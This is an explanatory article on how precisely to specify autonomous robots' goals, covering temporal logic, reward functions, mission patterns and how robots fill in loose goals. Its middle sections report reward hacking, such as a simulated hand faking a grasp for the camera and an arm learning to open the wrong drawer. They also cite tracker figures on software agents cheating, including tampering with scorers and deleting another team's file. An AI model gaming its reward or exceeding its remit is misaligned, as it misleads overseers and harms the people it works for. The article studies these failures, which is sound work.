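# How precisely to specify a robot's goals, and whether it may revise them

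## What a robot's goals are and how they can vary

An autonomous robot is a machine that senses its surroundings and acts in them without a person steering each movement. Its behaviour depends on its goals, the outcomes its planning and control software works towards. People supply some of these goals, as when a passenger gives a self-driving car an address. The software sets others along the way, such as changing lanes before an exit. Anyone who builds or uses such a robot must therefore decide how precisely to specify the goals they supply, and whether the robot may revise its goals once it is at work.

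People had little reason to ask either question about factory robots. The philosopher Totschnig (2019), in *Fully autonomous AI*, points out that these robots perform delicate tasks reliably because engineers have prepared their surroundings in detail. Robots are now moving into homes and streets, which have not been prepared this way. Frandino (2026), in *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?*, reported on a San Francisco company that is betting on humanoid robots to clean cluttered, unpredictable homes, where earlier automation had struggled.

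### An errand to the bank

In *What if*, a paper on the ethics of robots that create new goals, Rolf and Crook imagine a household robot whose owner asks it to get cash from the machine at the local bank. The robot's designers had only the inside of a home in mind, and the owner mentions almost none of the steps involved. The robot has to reach the bank, which means crossing roads safely and perhaps finding a way through crowds. It may have to queue. Then it has to operate the machine, take the cash and get itself and the money home.

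An agent is anything that senses its environment and acts to achieve goals. Its *final goal*, or ultimate purpose, is what it pursues for its own sake, which in this errand is having the cash at home. A *subgoal*, such as leaving the house, crossing the road or joining the queue, is a goal the agent adopts because it serves another goal. A *constraint*, such as "do not steal" or "do not knock anyone over", limits how the agent may pursue a goal. A constraint is hard if the robot may never break it, and soft if breaking it only counts against a plan. Most owners would want "do not steal" to be hard, but "do not hold up the queue" could be soft.

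Constraints of this sort are rules. A red light forbids a vehicle to go on but doesn't physically stop it as a concrete barrier would, as the computer scientist Sifakis (2026) notes in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*. So a robot follows a rule only if something in its design makes it do so. Rolf and Crook contrast the instruction to get cash from the bank with the instruction to steal it. Both end with the owner holding the money, and only the means differ. A purely domestic robot might have no concept of possession, since at home it may pick up any object its owner asks for. If the cash machine refused to pay out, such a robot might take cash from somewhere else without recognizing that anything was wrong.

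Whether fetching the cash is the robot's final goal depends on how its designers built it. If the software simply pursues the latest instruction, the cash is the final goal for as long as the errand lasts. If the designers gave the robot a standing goal of serving its owner, the errand is a subgoal, and the robot can drop it when the owner calls to cancel without changing its final goal. A subgoal can also become a final goal while the robot is running. Luck and d'Inverno (1998), in *Motivated Behaviour for Goal Adoption*, repeat a remark by the philosopher Aaron Sloman that sometimes "a mere subgoal comes to be valued as an end", because the agent has lost the information about why it adopted the subgoal. This would be the case if the robot went on queuing after the cancellation because it had kept the goal but not the reason for it.

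### States to reach, conditions to maintain, quantities to maximise

Having the cash at home is a goal of reaching a particular state of the world. Classical planning, the branch of AI that computes sequences of actions, typically expresses such a goal as a predicate on states (Abel and Ho, 2026, *The syntax and semantics of goals*). A predicate is a test that each possible state either passes or fails, and the robot has finished when the current state passes.

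Keeping enough charge in the battery to get home is a condition to maintain, so the robot never finishes it. In *Goals in Agent Systems*, van Riemsdijk, Dastani and Winikoff (2008) write both this kind of goal and goals to reach a state in temporal logic, a notation for statements about how things unfold over time. If φ stands for some fact, ◇φ means that φ holds eventually, which expresses a goal to reach a state, and □φ means that φ always holds, which expresses a goal to maintain a condition. The notation also covers cases in between, such as φ U ψ, which means that φ must hold until ψ becomes true, as when the robot has to keep hold of the cash until the owner takes it. Another is □(¬φ → ◇φ), which means that whenever φ fails, it must become true again later. Under this formula the battery may run low as long as the robot recharges it, whereas □φ requires that it never run low. The framework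 also allows goals to perform an action and goals to find something out, such as whether the cash machine is in service.

Sifakis similarly distinguishes transient goals, which the agent can set aside once it reaches them, from invariant goals, which he defines as constraints that the agent must continuously maintain. He argues that a robot needs both. A robot with only the invariant goal of harming nobody could satisfy it by never leaving the house, while one with only the transient goal of getting the cash could satisfy it by barging through the queue. Under Sifakis's definition, "do not knock anyone over" can be called either a hard constraint or a condition to maintain, and the robot has to do the same thing in either case.

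A goal can also be a quantity to maximise, with no point at which the robot has passed or failed. A *utility function* gives every outcome a number, and the agent tries to make that number as large as it can. For the errand, the number might fall with each minute the robot is away and each dollar the bank charges. The robot could then compare a nearby cash machine that charges a fee with a free one across town. A utility of 7 is meaningful only in comparison with the utilities of other outcomes. Abel and Ho cite John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's classic result that suitably consistent preferences fix a utility function only up to rescaling, so if *u* represents them, *au + b* does too, for any positive *a* and any *b*.

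A *reward function* gives a robot a score at each step, and the robot learns what to do from these scores. It might give the robot −1 for every second and +1,000 when the owner has the cash. In the standard formulation, the robot learns to maximise the expected value of the sum *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …, where *r*₀, *r*₁ and so on are the scores at successive steps and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later scores count for less.

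Not every goal fits this form. Abel and Ho restate a 2021 theorem that, for some sets of acceptable behaviour, no Markov reward function ranks every acceptable way of acting above every unacceptable one. Such functions score only the current situation, not the history that led to it. Suppose the way to the bank crosses two roads, each with a footbridge and a signal crossing, and the owner will accept either as long as the robot uses the same kind at both. At the second road, the crossing must score higher than the bridge for "crossing, crossing" to outscore "crossing, bridge", but the bridge must score higher for "bridge, bridge" to outscore "bridge, crossing", so no Markov reward function can meet both conditions. A designer can solve this by including the robot's memory of the first road in the current situation, but only after noticing that the memory matters.

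### Specificity and other dimensions

*Goal Reasoning* (Aha 2018), a survey of agents that deliberate about which goals to pursue and may change them, lists six dimensions along which goals vary, adapted from van Riemsdijk and colleagues. One is type: a goal may refer to a state, such as having cash, or to an action, such as pressing the buttons on a cash machine. Goals also differ in duration (a moment or a stretch of time) and purpose (gathering knowledge or using it). A goal may be conditional ("if the machine is broken, try the one at the station"). Goals also differ in whether they can be interrupted, which Aha calls persistence.

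The remaining dimension, specificity, matters most for how people should instruct robots. A goal may refer to a concrete instance or to an abstraction, such as a region of possible states. "Withdraw $60 from the machine on the corner and put it on the kitchen table by noon" allows very few acceptable outcomes, while "Get some cash" allows many, and the owner may not be equally happy with all of them. Constraints also vary in specificity, from "stay a metre away from pedestrians" to "don't be a nuisance".

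Some goals are also loose in that nobody can say exactly which outcomes would satisfy them. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) gives the examples of an artist who wants to make a "good" piece of art and a university department that wants to produce new scientific insight. The department can still build dependable ways of pursuing its aim, but its progress is harder to measure because judging success is partly subjective. This is a problem for a robot, because its software needs some test for when to stop.

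A precisely stated goal can still be hard to carry out. Molina (2026), in *What is an intelligent system?*, describes an "abstraction gap" between the coarse terms in which a user states a task and the fine-grained actions that carry it out. A thermostat set to 21 °C has almost no gap, since it only compares a temperature with a threshold. The gap is wide for a self-driving car told "Take me to the airport", because the car must turn the request into acceleration, braking and steering. Adding the terminal and door number makes the request more exact, but the car must still do nearly all of that translation.

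### A mission and the goals that serve it

That translation produces subgoals, which can change while the purpose behind them stays the same. Sifakis calls this purpose the agent's mission, the "why" of its existence, and distinguishes it from the goals the agent must achieve to fulfil it. A self-driving car's mission might be to carry people from a starting point to a destination, while its goals include avoiding collisions, keeping to a path, overtaking, merging and parking. The mix of goals differs between a motorway and a city centre, and designers or the car itself can add or alter goals without changing the mission. In the vocabulary used above, the mission is the final goal, and the goals that serve it are subgoals and constraints.

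Sifakis separates both from operating conditions, which are internal states the robot needs to work at all, such as enough charge, sound brakes, and software without critical faults. These conditions are not goals themselves, but when one fails, the robot has to form a goal to restore it. The cash-fetching robot may therefore stop to recharge even though the owner didn't ask for it and the errand didn't require it.

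### Two meanings of autonomy

How much of this a robot must do for itself to count as autonomous is a matter on which even official vocabularies differ. ISO's *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021), from the International Organization for Standardization, defines autonomy as the ability to perform intended tasks without human intervention, on the basis of the robot's current state and what it senses. A year later ISO and its sister body for electrical standards published a vocabulary for AI. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022) reserves the word for systems that can modify their own goal or intended domain of use without outside control or oversight. A robot that fetches cash unaided is autonomous under the robotics definition. Under the AI definition it is only automated, unless it can also change what it is for. (That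 definition leaves open whether swapping one subgoal for another would be enough.)

In *Autonomy*, Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe describe the same split in research on software agents. Some researchers define autonomy as the degree to which an agent achieves its goals without intervention. Luck and colleagues define it as the ability to generate one's own goals, which they treat as all or nothing. They say these goals come from motivations, which are standing desires or preferences. Greed is a motivation rather than a goal because it describes no state of affairs to bring about, but it may lead to the goal of robbing a bank. Luck and d'Inverno give the example of a robot that rivets panels onto a hull. The robot is an agent because it serves a goal, but it is autonomous only if it also has motivations, such as hunger.

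Totschnig's definition of autonomy requires more than generating goals. He observes that in philosophy autonomy generally means the capacity to "give oneself the law", in Kant's phrase, and he uses *full autonomy* for an agent's ability to decide its own final goal. In the model of Luck and colleagues, an agent's motivations may be innate and fixed in range, so a robot could keep producing new goals from motivations it could not change. Totschnig would not call that robot autonomous, since he excludes any agent with a predetermined and unchangeable purpose. He argues that a fully autonomous artificial agent is possible in principle, but does not suggest that anyone could build one today.

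The question of whether a robot may revise its goals can therefore be about its subgoals or its final goal. A robot that finds a road closed and takes another has replaced a subgoal. One that permanently gave up housework to pursue knowledge would have replaced its final goal. People can allow the first kind of change and forbid the second.

### Precision and freedom are separate

The precision of a goal and the robot's freedom to choose subgoals can vary independently. The owner can name the machine, the amount and the deadline but let the robot choose the route, or can say "get some cash" and then approve every move from a phone. Molina grades autonomy in five levels by how much the user intervenes. At the third level, the system acts but needs the user to confirm each action. At the fifth, the user specifies the task and the system does the rest. Neither description depends on how precisely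 the user worded the task.

How precisely to specify a robot's goals and whether to let it revise them also depend on different facts. How exact an instruction can be depends largely on how well its author knows what would count as success. For Aha, the case for letting a robot choose its own goals depends on whether a human operator is always available and whether anyone can list in advance the right goal for every situation. An underwater vehicle that may be out of contact for weeks needs the freedom to change its goals even if its orders are precise.

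| | The robot chooses its subgoals | A person sets or approves every step |
|---|---|---|
| Exact goal | A self-driving car receives an address and works out the route, lane changes and parking | A factory robot rivets a panel in a fixed position, following a programmed sequence |
| Loose goal | A humanoid receives the request "I forgot my medicine, can you get it for me?" and works out how to fetch it | A household robot receives the request "tidy up", proposes each action and waits for the owner's approval |

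The medicine request comes from a demonstration in *HomeBody* (2026), in which Huh, Gu and colleagues connected GPT Astra, a model that takes in images and text, to a Unitree G1 humanoid in a kitchen the robot had not seen before. The medicine was out of view when the request came, so the system searched its stored images to find it. The model chooses which skills to use and in what order, and when an action fails, it receives that result and can change what it does next. It can choose subgoals only within limits, because it works by calling skills from a library that the researchers supplied, such as walking to a place, picking up an object and opening a drawer.

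## Exactly specified goals: what they make possible and how they fail

A goal is exact when its wording determines, for any course of events it can describe, whether the robot has succeeded or how well it has done. "Keep an eye on the building overnight" is not exact, because two supervisors could watch the same night's recordings and disagree about whether the robot did its job. Engineers remove this disagreement by writing the goal in a notation that a computer can evaluate.

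### One patrol written three ways

Suppose a security robot has to patrol a lobby, a loading dock and an archive. A classical planner needs a target state. As Aha sets out the problem, the planner receives an initial state *i*, a goal state *g* and a model of the available actions, and it produces a plan π, a sequence of actions that leads from *i* to *g*. Patrolling never ends, so no single state counts as having patrolled, and the engineer has to cut the task into rounds. The target for one round could be

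checked(lobby) ∧ checked(dock) ∧ checked(archive) ∧ at(charger)

Here ∧ means "and", checked(lobby) becomes true once the robot has inspected the lobby, and at(charger) is true while the robot stands on its charger. The robot has finished when all four facts hold. Other software must then reset the three "checked" facts and restart the planner for the next round.

Temporal logic can express the whole patrol in one line:

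□◇*l*₁ ∧ □◇*l*₂ ∧ □◇*l*₃

*l*₁ is true whenever the robot is in the lobby, *l*₂ whenever it is at the dock and *l*₃ whenever it is in the archive. Since □ means "always" and ◇ means "eventually", □◇*l*₁ means that however long the mission has already run, the robot will be in the lobby again. Patrolling requires this of all three places, which is written □◇*l*₁ ∧ □◇*l*₂ ∧ □◇*l*₃. *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions* (Menghi, Tsigkanos et al., 2019) gives this formula for patrolling, with G and F in place of □ and ◇. A robot that visits all three places once and then only goes back and forth between the lobby and the archive violates the formula, because it never returns to the dock.

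A reward function has to turn the patrol into scores. The obvious choice is one point for each arrival at any of the three places. But if the lobby and the archive are one minute apart and the dock is ten minutes from both, a robot that shuttles between the lobby and the archive earns 60 points an hour, while one that makes the full 21-minute round earns fewer than nine. A better choice is

*r*ₜ = −(*a*₁ + *a*₂ + *a*₃)

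where *r*ₜ is the score at minute *t*, and *a*₁, *a*₂ and *a*₃ are the minutes since the robot last visited the lobby, the dock and the archive. A neglected place now costs the robot more with every minute, so shuttling no longer pays, provided that the discount γ is close enough to 1 for later costs to matter. This version also ranks patrols by how promptly the robot returns to each place. The temporal-logic formula doesn't, and a robot that visited the dock once a year would satisfy it.

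### A catalogue of missions

Writing such formulas is hard even for experts. Menghi and colleagues give the example of a robot that must visit the kitchen and then the office. If *k* is true in the kitchen and *o* in the office, an expert might write ◇(*k* ∧ ◇*o*), which means that the robot is at some point in the kitchen and later in the office. But a robot that enters the office first, then the kitchen, then the office again also satisfies this formula. To rule this out, the expert has to add (¬*o*) U *k*, which means that the robot stays out of the office until it has reached the kitchen.

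To save engineers from solving the same problems repeatedly, Menghi and colleagues collected 245 mission requirements from 306 robotics papers and distilled them into 22 patterns. Each pattern has a name, a statement of its intent and a template formula with slots for places and actions. Five of the patterns could fit the instruction "patrol the lobby, the dock and the archive":

- Patrolling: the robot keeps visiting all three, in any order.
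- Sequenced patrolling: the robot keeps visiting them in the stated sequence, but may make extra visits out of turn.
- Ordered patrolling: the robot may not visit a later place before an earlier one.
- Strict ordered patrolling: the robot also may not return to a place before it has visited the next.
- Fair patrolling: the numbers of visits to the places never differ by more than one.

The supervisor who gave the instruction may not have considered which of these they meant. Most of the 441 requirements the team used to evaluate the catalogue were ambiguous in a similar way. Once engineers had settled on a meaning, the patterns could usually express it. The patterns could also produce 1,154 of 1,251 existing formal specifications.

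Researchers still build on the catalogue. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026) draws on it for software that turns instructions in ordinary language into formulas. Its one-pass translator scored 79.1% on 452 instruction-formula pairs that were not used in the design. When such a translator errs, the robot receives an exactly specified goal that nobody intended.

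### What exactness makes possible

People can check an exact goal before the robot moves. A model checker is a program that searches every possible course of events in a model of the robot and its surroundings for one that breaks a formula. Menghi and colleagues used one to test their templates on 12 randomly generated buildings, and they also ran plans in a simulator to see whether the robot behaved as intended. They then wrote five missions with Bosch and PAL Robotics, two makers of service robots, and passed the formulas to a planner. Real robots carried out the resulting plans correctly. Checks like these depend on the model of the building, so a verified plan can still fail if a door that is open in the model is locked in reality. An engineer also can't use a model checker to find out that ◇(*k* ∧ ◇*o*) was the wrong formula to write without supplying the right one for comparison.

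Some exact goals also let the robot or its supervisor recognize failure. Waiting can never prove that a robot has violated □◇*l*₂, because the robot could still visit the dock later. The engineer has to add a deadline, such as □◇≤₆₀*l*₂, which means that at every moment the robot will be at the dock within 60 minutes. If an hour passes without a visit, the software can raise an alarm. Some planners also label each action with the state it should produce, so that the robot can notice a problem at the first unexpected observation.

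After an accident, a written goal helps people trace responsibility. Suppose a robot goes to the office first when it should have gone to the kitchen. If the engineer left out (¬*o*) U *k*, the robot met its specification and the engineer made the mistake. If the engineer included it, investigators can look for a fault in the planner, the map or the motors. If somebody had only told the robot to "visit the kitchen and the office", they could argue over whether anything had gone wrong.

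Blame is harder to assign when the exact goal is a reward function. In *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 cases of surprising AI behaviour, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) write that most experienced developers expect most reward functions to have loopholes. They advise developers to keep distrusting a new objective even after extensive testing. A loophole is therefore weak evidence of carelessness, and it matters more whether the developers looked for one before deploying the robot.

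### Situations the author did not foresee

An exact goal covers only the situations its designer thought of. In principle, the designer could solve this by supplying what Aha describes as a complete function *F*: *S* → *G*, where *S* is the set of all situations the robot can encounter, *G* is the set of goals, and *F*(*s*) is the goal it should pursue in situation *s*. The robot would never have to reason about its goals, because it could look up the right one. Aha considers such a function infeasible in rich environments, and simple counting suggests why. Twenty yes-or-no facts about a building, such as whether the dock door is locked or the floor is wet, combine into 2²⁰ situations, just over a million, and forty combine into about 1.1 trillion.

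Rules can shrink the table, since "if there is smoke, go to the nearest exit" covers half of those situations in one line. But a rule can refer only to facts the robot represents. The household robot that Rolf and Crook imagined had no concept of possession, so it could not have followed a rule about other people's money. The patrol formula has a similar gap, since a robot that comes across an unconscious person in the archive satisfies the formula by rolling on to the lobby.

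A designer can make the function complete on paper by adding a default, such as "in any other situation, stop and call the operator". This may work well in a warehouse with staff on hand, but it works badly when the robot is halfway across a road, and it fails for an underwater vehicle that is out of contact for weeks. The robot also has to detect that its situation is not on the list, which it can't do if it has no way to represent what makes the situation unusual.

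Designers also leave constraints unstated because they can't imagine anyone breaking them. Dharna and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers wanted a simulated humanoid to discover as many ways of walking as possible, classified by how much of the time each foot touched the ground. The researchers assumed that zero was unreachable. Simulations like this normally end a trial when the torso drops below a set height, but the researchers removed that limit to see what would happen, which left nothing in the task that required the humanoid to stay upright. It fell over immediately and learned to push itself along with its hips, its feet almost never touching the ground.

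### Rewarding the wrong thing

In the cases above the specification is silent about something that matters. It can also cover a situation and score it wrongly. Take a cleaning robot that earns one point for each unit of dirt it collects from a floor with 10 units on it. If it collects them all and stops, it earns 10 points. If it then empties its bin onto the floor, collects the dirt again, and repeats this until it has done so three times, it earns 10 + 3 × 10 = 40. The floor ends up equally clean either way. The scoring sets no limit, so a robot that does this *n* times earns 10(1 + *n*) points. (Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence* has a version of this example without the numbers.)

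*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) uses *R\** for the true reward, which captures what people want, and *R̂* for the proxy reward, the approximation from which the robot learns. Reward hacking becomes possible when, for some situation *s* and action *a*, *R̂*(*s*, *a*) is much greater than *R\**(*s*, *a*). Suppose the owner values each unit of dirt off the floor at one point. Collecting 10 units is then worth +10 under both rewards, but emptying the bin onto the floor is worth −10 to the owner and 0 under the proxy. Three emptyings account for the whole difference between the robot's 40 points and the 10 that the owner would award. The designer can therefore repair the reward by deducting a point for each unit the robot drops.

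The same reward would be harmless in a robot that could not open its own bin, so a designer has to examine the reward and the surroundings together. Dharna and colleagues draw this lesson from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game in which players also score by hitting targets along the course. A software agent trained on the score found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing. It circled there, crashing and catching fire, and scored on average 20% more than human players without finishing the race. With a different layout, the same scoring might have produced an ordinary racer.

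Repairs can also fail. Dharna and colleagues point out that if the designer instead penalizes visible clutter, a robot may hide things in the wrong cabinets or under tables. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes another difficulty, using a simulated robot on a grid that should visit tomato plants but also earns proxy reward at a sprinkler. The best policy under the proxy is to go to the sprinkler and stay there. If the designer corrects the reward using only records of what the robot did, the corrections cover only the few squares it visited. The robot may then settle on neighbouring squares whose scores are still too high, and never reach the tomatoes. Inverse reward design is meant to make the robot less dependent on such repairs by having it treat the reward it receives as evidence of what the designer wanted.

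The worry is older than learning robots of this kind. In the 1960 *Science* article "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation", the mathematician Norbert Wiener considered machines that finish acting before people can step in. Wiener warned that anyone who uses such a machine had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really desire and not a "colorful imitation" of it. Wiener recalled the sorcerer's apprentice, who sets a broom to fetching water and nearly drowns because he can't stop it. On this account, the danger depends on both a wrong purpose and a machine that people cannot interrupt in time. The owner of the cleaning robot can switch it off, but only if somebody is home to see what it is doing.

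### Cases from robotics

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, treats reward hacking as an everyday practical problem and gives the example of a robot that triggers a sensor without completing its task. Dharna and colleagues retell a 2017 case in which people effectively served as the sensor, judging from video clips which attempts by a simulated robot hand came closer to grasping an object. The robot learned to block the camera's view of the object with its hand, which looked like a grasp on screen. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

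A robot can learn the wrong behavior from a well-specified reward if its simulator is inaccurate. In *Toward Sim-to-Real Directional Semantic Grasping* (2019), a simulated gripper earned its reward only if it was holding the object after lifting it, which is hard to fault as a definition of a grasp. But the robot learned to exploit a flaw in the physics software by pressing the gripper down on top of the object until the fingers snapped into place around it.

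*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer, with rewards from Robometer, a model that watches images of an attempt and scores it against the instruction. Before this training, the arm opened the middle drawer in 17.2% of attempts, and in another 14.1% it pulled the upper drawer further open instead. Training raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points and the rate of wrong-drawer failures by 10.9. When the reward instead came from the simulator's record of whether the middle drawer had opened, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures barely changed.

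They then ran the trained policies on a Franka Research 3, a real robot arm, with 120 trials for each condition.

| Policy on the real arm | Right drawer opened | Wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer's scores | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on the simulator's record | 20.0% | 10.0% |

Both kinds of outcome rise because this type of training multiplies the probability of each outcome by a factor that grows exponentially with its score, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 100%. Most of the untrained arm's failures opened nothing and scored low, while opening the wrong drawer scored higher because it looked like progress. Suppose 17% of attempts open the right drawer, 14% the wrong one and 69% neither, and that the factor is 3 for opening either drawer and 1 for opening neither. The weights become 51, 42 and 69, which rescale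 to about 31%, 26% and 43%. Both increases come at the expense of attempts that opened neither drawer.

A developer could easily miss this. Robometer scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, but only 54% of the time when the failure was a wrong drawer, where chance would give 50%. The textbook's advice to log real task results separately from the reward would not have been enough, because real success was rising. The developer would have had to count wrong-drawer openings specifically. Luo and colleagues' repair was to score each attempt again on images that the computer had edited to put every object not named in the instruction back in its original place. On the real arm, this gave 18.3% success and 10.8% wrong-drawer failures. The robots in these trials still failed most of the time, so the figures are better evidence of the mechanism than of how often a finished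 product would go wrong.

Outside tests like this one are valuable because each reward model's own authors report how well it resists hacking, according to *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of methods for verifying robot behaviour. The survey proposes scoring every attempt twice, once with the model that trained the robot and once with a panel of models that played no part in training. A robot that has really improved should score well on both.

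### How often software agents cheat

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, measures similar behaviour in software agents, not robots. For each of 20 models, it reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. The journalist Faisal (2026) reports tracker scores of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. The margins of error are wide; Claude Opus 5.5, for example, also scored 4.1%, with an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%.

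Cheating here includes tampering with the scorer and reaching a goal in a way that undermines it or crosses a line the agent should respect. In one example from Faisal, an agent was asked to free up space in a shared store of software files and deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. A household robot would make the same kind of mistake if it cleared a table by throwing away somebody's paperwork.

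These rates can't be carried over to robots, even though developers now use language models to plan robots' actions, as Huh and colleagues did with their humanoid. A robot has different shortcuts available, and they have to work physically. But the rates vary between models, and some models finish the same tasks while almost never taking the shortcut, so a flawed measure does not by itself determine how often an agent exploits it.

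### Enough instead of as much as possible

The cleaning robot goes wrong because it can always earn more points. In a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, an AI with the goal of maximising paper clips is dangerous for the same reason. Dennis (2020), in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, points out that much of AI doesn't use goals of this kind. A planner works towards a target state, so its equivalent goal might be "enough paper clips".

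If the cleaning robot's goal is to collect 10 units, it stops once it has them, because it has nothing to gain from emptying its bin. A limit on repetition would also help. The catalogue of Menghi and colleagues includes patterns for "at most", "at least" and "exactly" a given number of visits, and illustrates "at most" with a cleaning robot that should not clean a room more than three times. Dennis adds that an agent with little time or memory may do better to take a good enough action quickly than to search longer for the best one.

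But a goal of collecting "enough" still fails if it measures the wrong thing. If the floor has only 6 units of dirt and the goal is to collect 10, the robot has to drop at least 4 of them and pick them up again. The designer can avoid this by making the goal a clean floor, but that corrects the measure and would have helped the maximising robot too.

A robot can also pass the test for "enough" without having done the task. The simulated hand only had to look as if it was grasping the object. Luo and colleagues tested this more directly with Robometer's published training method, which ends an attempt once the model's estimated probability of success exceeds 0.6. In one set of drawer attempts, 89% of the wrong-drawer failures passed that threshold, compared with 73% of the real successes. Training with this method increased wrong-drawer failures by 11.1 percentage points, about as much as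 training on the success score alone.

A threshold does not necessarily stop the robot from maximising either. A designer can express "enough" as a utility function that equals 1 if the robot has collected at least 10 units of dirt and 0 otherwise. A robot that maximises the expected value of this function maximises the probability that it has collected enough. Its sensors are imperfect, so it can always raise that probability slightly by weighing the dirt again or collecting some extra, and it might pursue instrumental subgoals, such as staying switched on, to do so. The designer can tell it to stop at 95% confidence, but must then choose that threshold too, and the rule works only if the robot estimates its own confidence accurately.

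Asking for "enough" also doesn't limit how the robot achieves the goal, so a robot that needs ten paper clips could take them from somebody's desk. And someone has to decide how much is enough. An owner who asks for a clean kitchen has rarely considered how many crumbs may stay under the table, so the robot or its designer has to decide.

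## How a robot fills in a loosely stated goal

Roboticists have worked on several ways for a robot to fill in what a loosely stated goal leaves open. The robot can store the general purpose behind a request and work out what would satisfy it in each new room. It can also treat the stated goal as evidence of what the person intended, or ask for clarification.

### Purposes, desires and goals

Suppose a user wants fruit sorted into different containers. In one kitchen this means bananas in a basket and pineapples in a case, and in another it means apples in a pot and pears on a plate. *Purpose for Open-Ended Learning Robots* (Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues, 2024) describes such cases in three layers. A *purpose* is what the designer or user wants from the robot, stated without naming a particular setting, such as having the fruit sorted. A *desire* is the robot's internal representation of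 that purpose and is just as general. A *goal* is specific to one setting, such as putting these apples in that pot.

The framework expresses a purpose as a utility function over a few quantities. If the user wants some apples in a basket on the table, the quantities could be the number of apples in the basket and the basket's distance from the table. Utility rises with the number of apples and falls with the distance, and the purpose consists of every combination whose utility is not zero. Negative utilities mark outcomes to avoid. The robot converts its sensor readings into its own version of these quantities, and any scene that scores above zero is a goal it can pursue in that setting. The robot can also prefer some acceptable outcomes to others.

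Baldassarre and colleagues call the desires that designers build into a robot *needs*, such as keeping the battery charged and not hurting people. Needs can also concern knowledge, as when a robot has to collect pictures of fruit to train its own classifier. A *mission* is a desire that the robot learns, usually from a user, and each outcome in the mission gets the utility of the matching outcome in the user's purpose. Robots might also create missions for themselves as steps towards other desires. Those missions would be subgoals, as defined above, while needs and all other missions are final goals.

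A user and a robot perceive a kitchen through different senses, so nobody can directly compare the user's purpose with the robot's desire. Baldassarre and colleagues instead compare the physical states that each corresponds to. If these states are the same in every setting, the purpose and desire are aligned, which they call *triangular alignment*. Suppose the user would accept pears on a plate, but the robot's desire covers only containers with sides. The two agree in a kitchen that has only bowls, and the mismatch appears only when the robot moves to a kitchen with plates. The robot may still be useful if the two partly overlap.

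### Practising before the request comes

Baldassarre and colleagues designed the framework for *open-ended learning*, in which a robot sets its own practice goals and has no assigned task. Designers usually drive this practice with intrinsic motivations, which are rewards for finding something new, for being surprised or for getting better at something. The measure of success is how well the robot later performs the tasks that people give it:

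θ\* = arg max E[*R*(*g*)], with *g* ~ τ and *a* ~ π(*a* | *s*, *g*, θ)

Here θ stands for the adjustable parameters of the robot's controller, and θ\* for their best setting. τ is the distribution of goals that people might later assign, *g* is one goal drawn from it, and *R*(*g*) is the total reward for the robot's performance on that goal. The policy π gives the probability that the robot takes action *a* in state *s* when pursuing *g*. E is the average over goals and actions.

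In principle, τ covers every possible goal in the environment, and a real home has endlessly many. A robot that follows novelty alone may spend its limited practice time on skills nobody wants. It may also search through somebody's bag, break fragile objects or enter a forbidden room. A purpose narrows practice to goals that matter to the user.

How broadly the robot should practise within a purpose depends on what the user will ask for. Take two apples, two pears and two containers, so that the apples can go on the left and the pears on the right, or the other way round. Suppose the robot manages the first arrangement in 95% of attempts and the second in 25%. If the user only wants sorted fruit, the robot should be judged by its best arrangement, 0.95. If the user will later say which fruit goes where, the robot needs to be good at all of them, and the relevant score is the average:

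∫ 1(*o* ∈ *O*ᴳ) *R*(*o*) d*o* / ∫ 1(*o* ∈ *O*ᴳ) d*o*

*O*ᴳ is the set of observations that satisfy the desire in this kitchen. The function 1(*o* ∈ *O*ᴳ) equals 1 when *o* is in that set and 0 otherwise, and *R*(*o*) is now the robot's competence at bringing *o* about, from 0 to 1. With two arrangements, the average is (0.95 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.60, so the robot has a lot left to learn under the objective that uses the average, though it is nearly finished under the other.

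### Alignment, grounding and arbitration

A robot can fail at several points between being given a purpose and sorting the fruit. The *alignment problem* is to make the robot's desire match the purpose. A designer can hardwire the desire, or the robot can infer it from examples of finished work. The user and the robot can also use the same sentence, such as "fruits sorted into different containers". But Baldassarre and colleagues point out that they may still connect its words to different things in the world, as they would if only one of them counted tomatoes as fruit.

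They illustrate alignment with an imaginary robot whose user gives it the mission of visiting a person during the day, worth 1 point per visit. The robot also visits at night, when the person is asleep, because the mission doesn't penalize night visits. The user then adds a reward of up to 1 point for recharging at night and a penalty of 10 points for visiting at night. A night on which the robot does both now scores at most 1 − 10 = −9. The user had always wanted undisturbed sleep but didn't think to say so until after watching the robot. When people discover a purpose this way, the robot needs to be harmless enough that they can safely learn from its mistakes.

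The *grounding problem* is to find goals that satisfy a desire in a new setting. Baldassarre and colleagues suggest that the robot could use computer vision to pick out the fruits and containers, imagine an arrangement of them that satisfies the mission, and adopt that arrangement as its goal. Recognition errors would then lead to wrong goals. If the vision software mistakes a lemon for a ball, the robot will leave the lemon on the table and register the task as complete.

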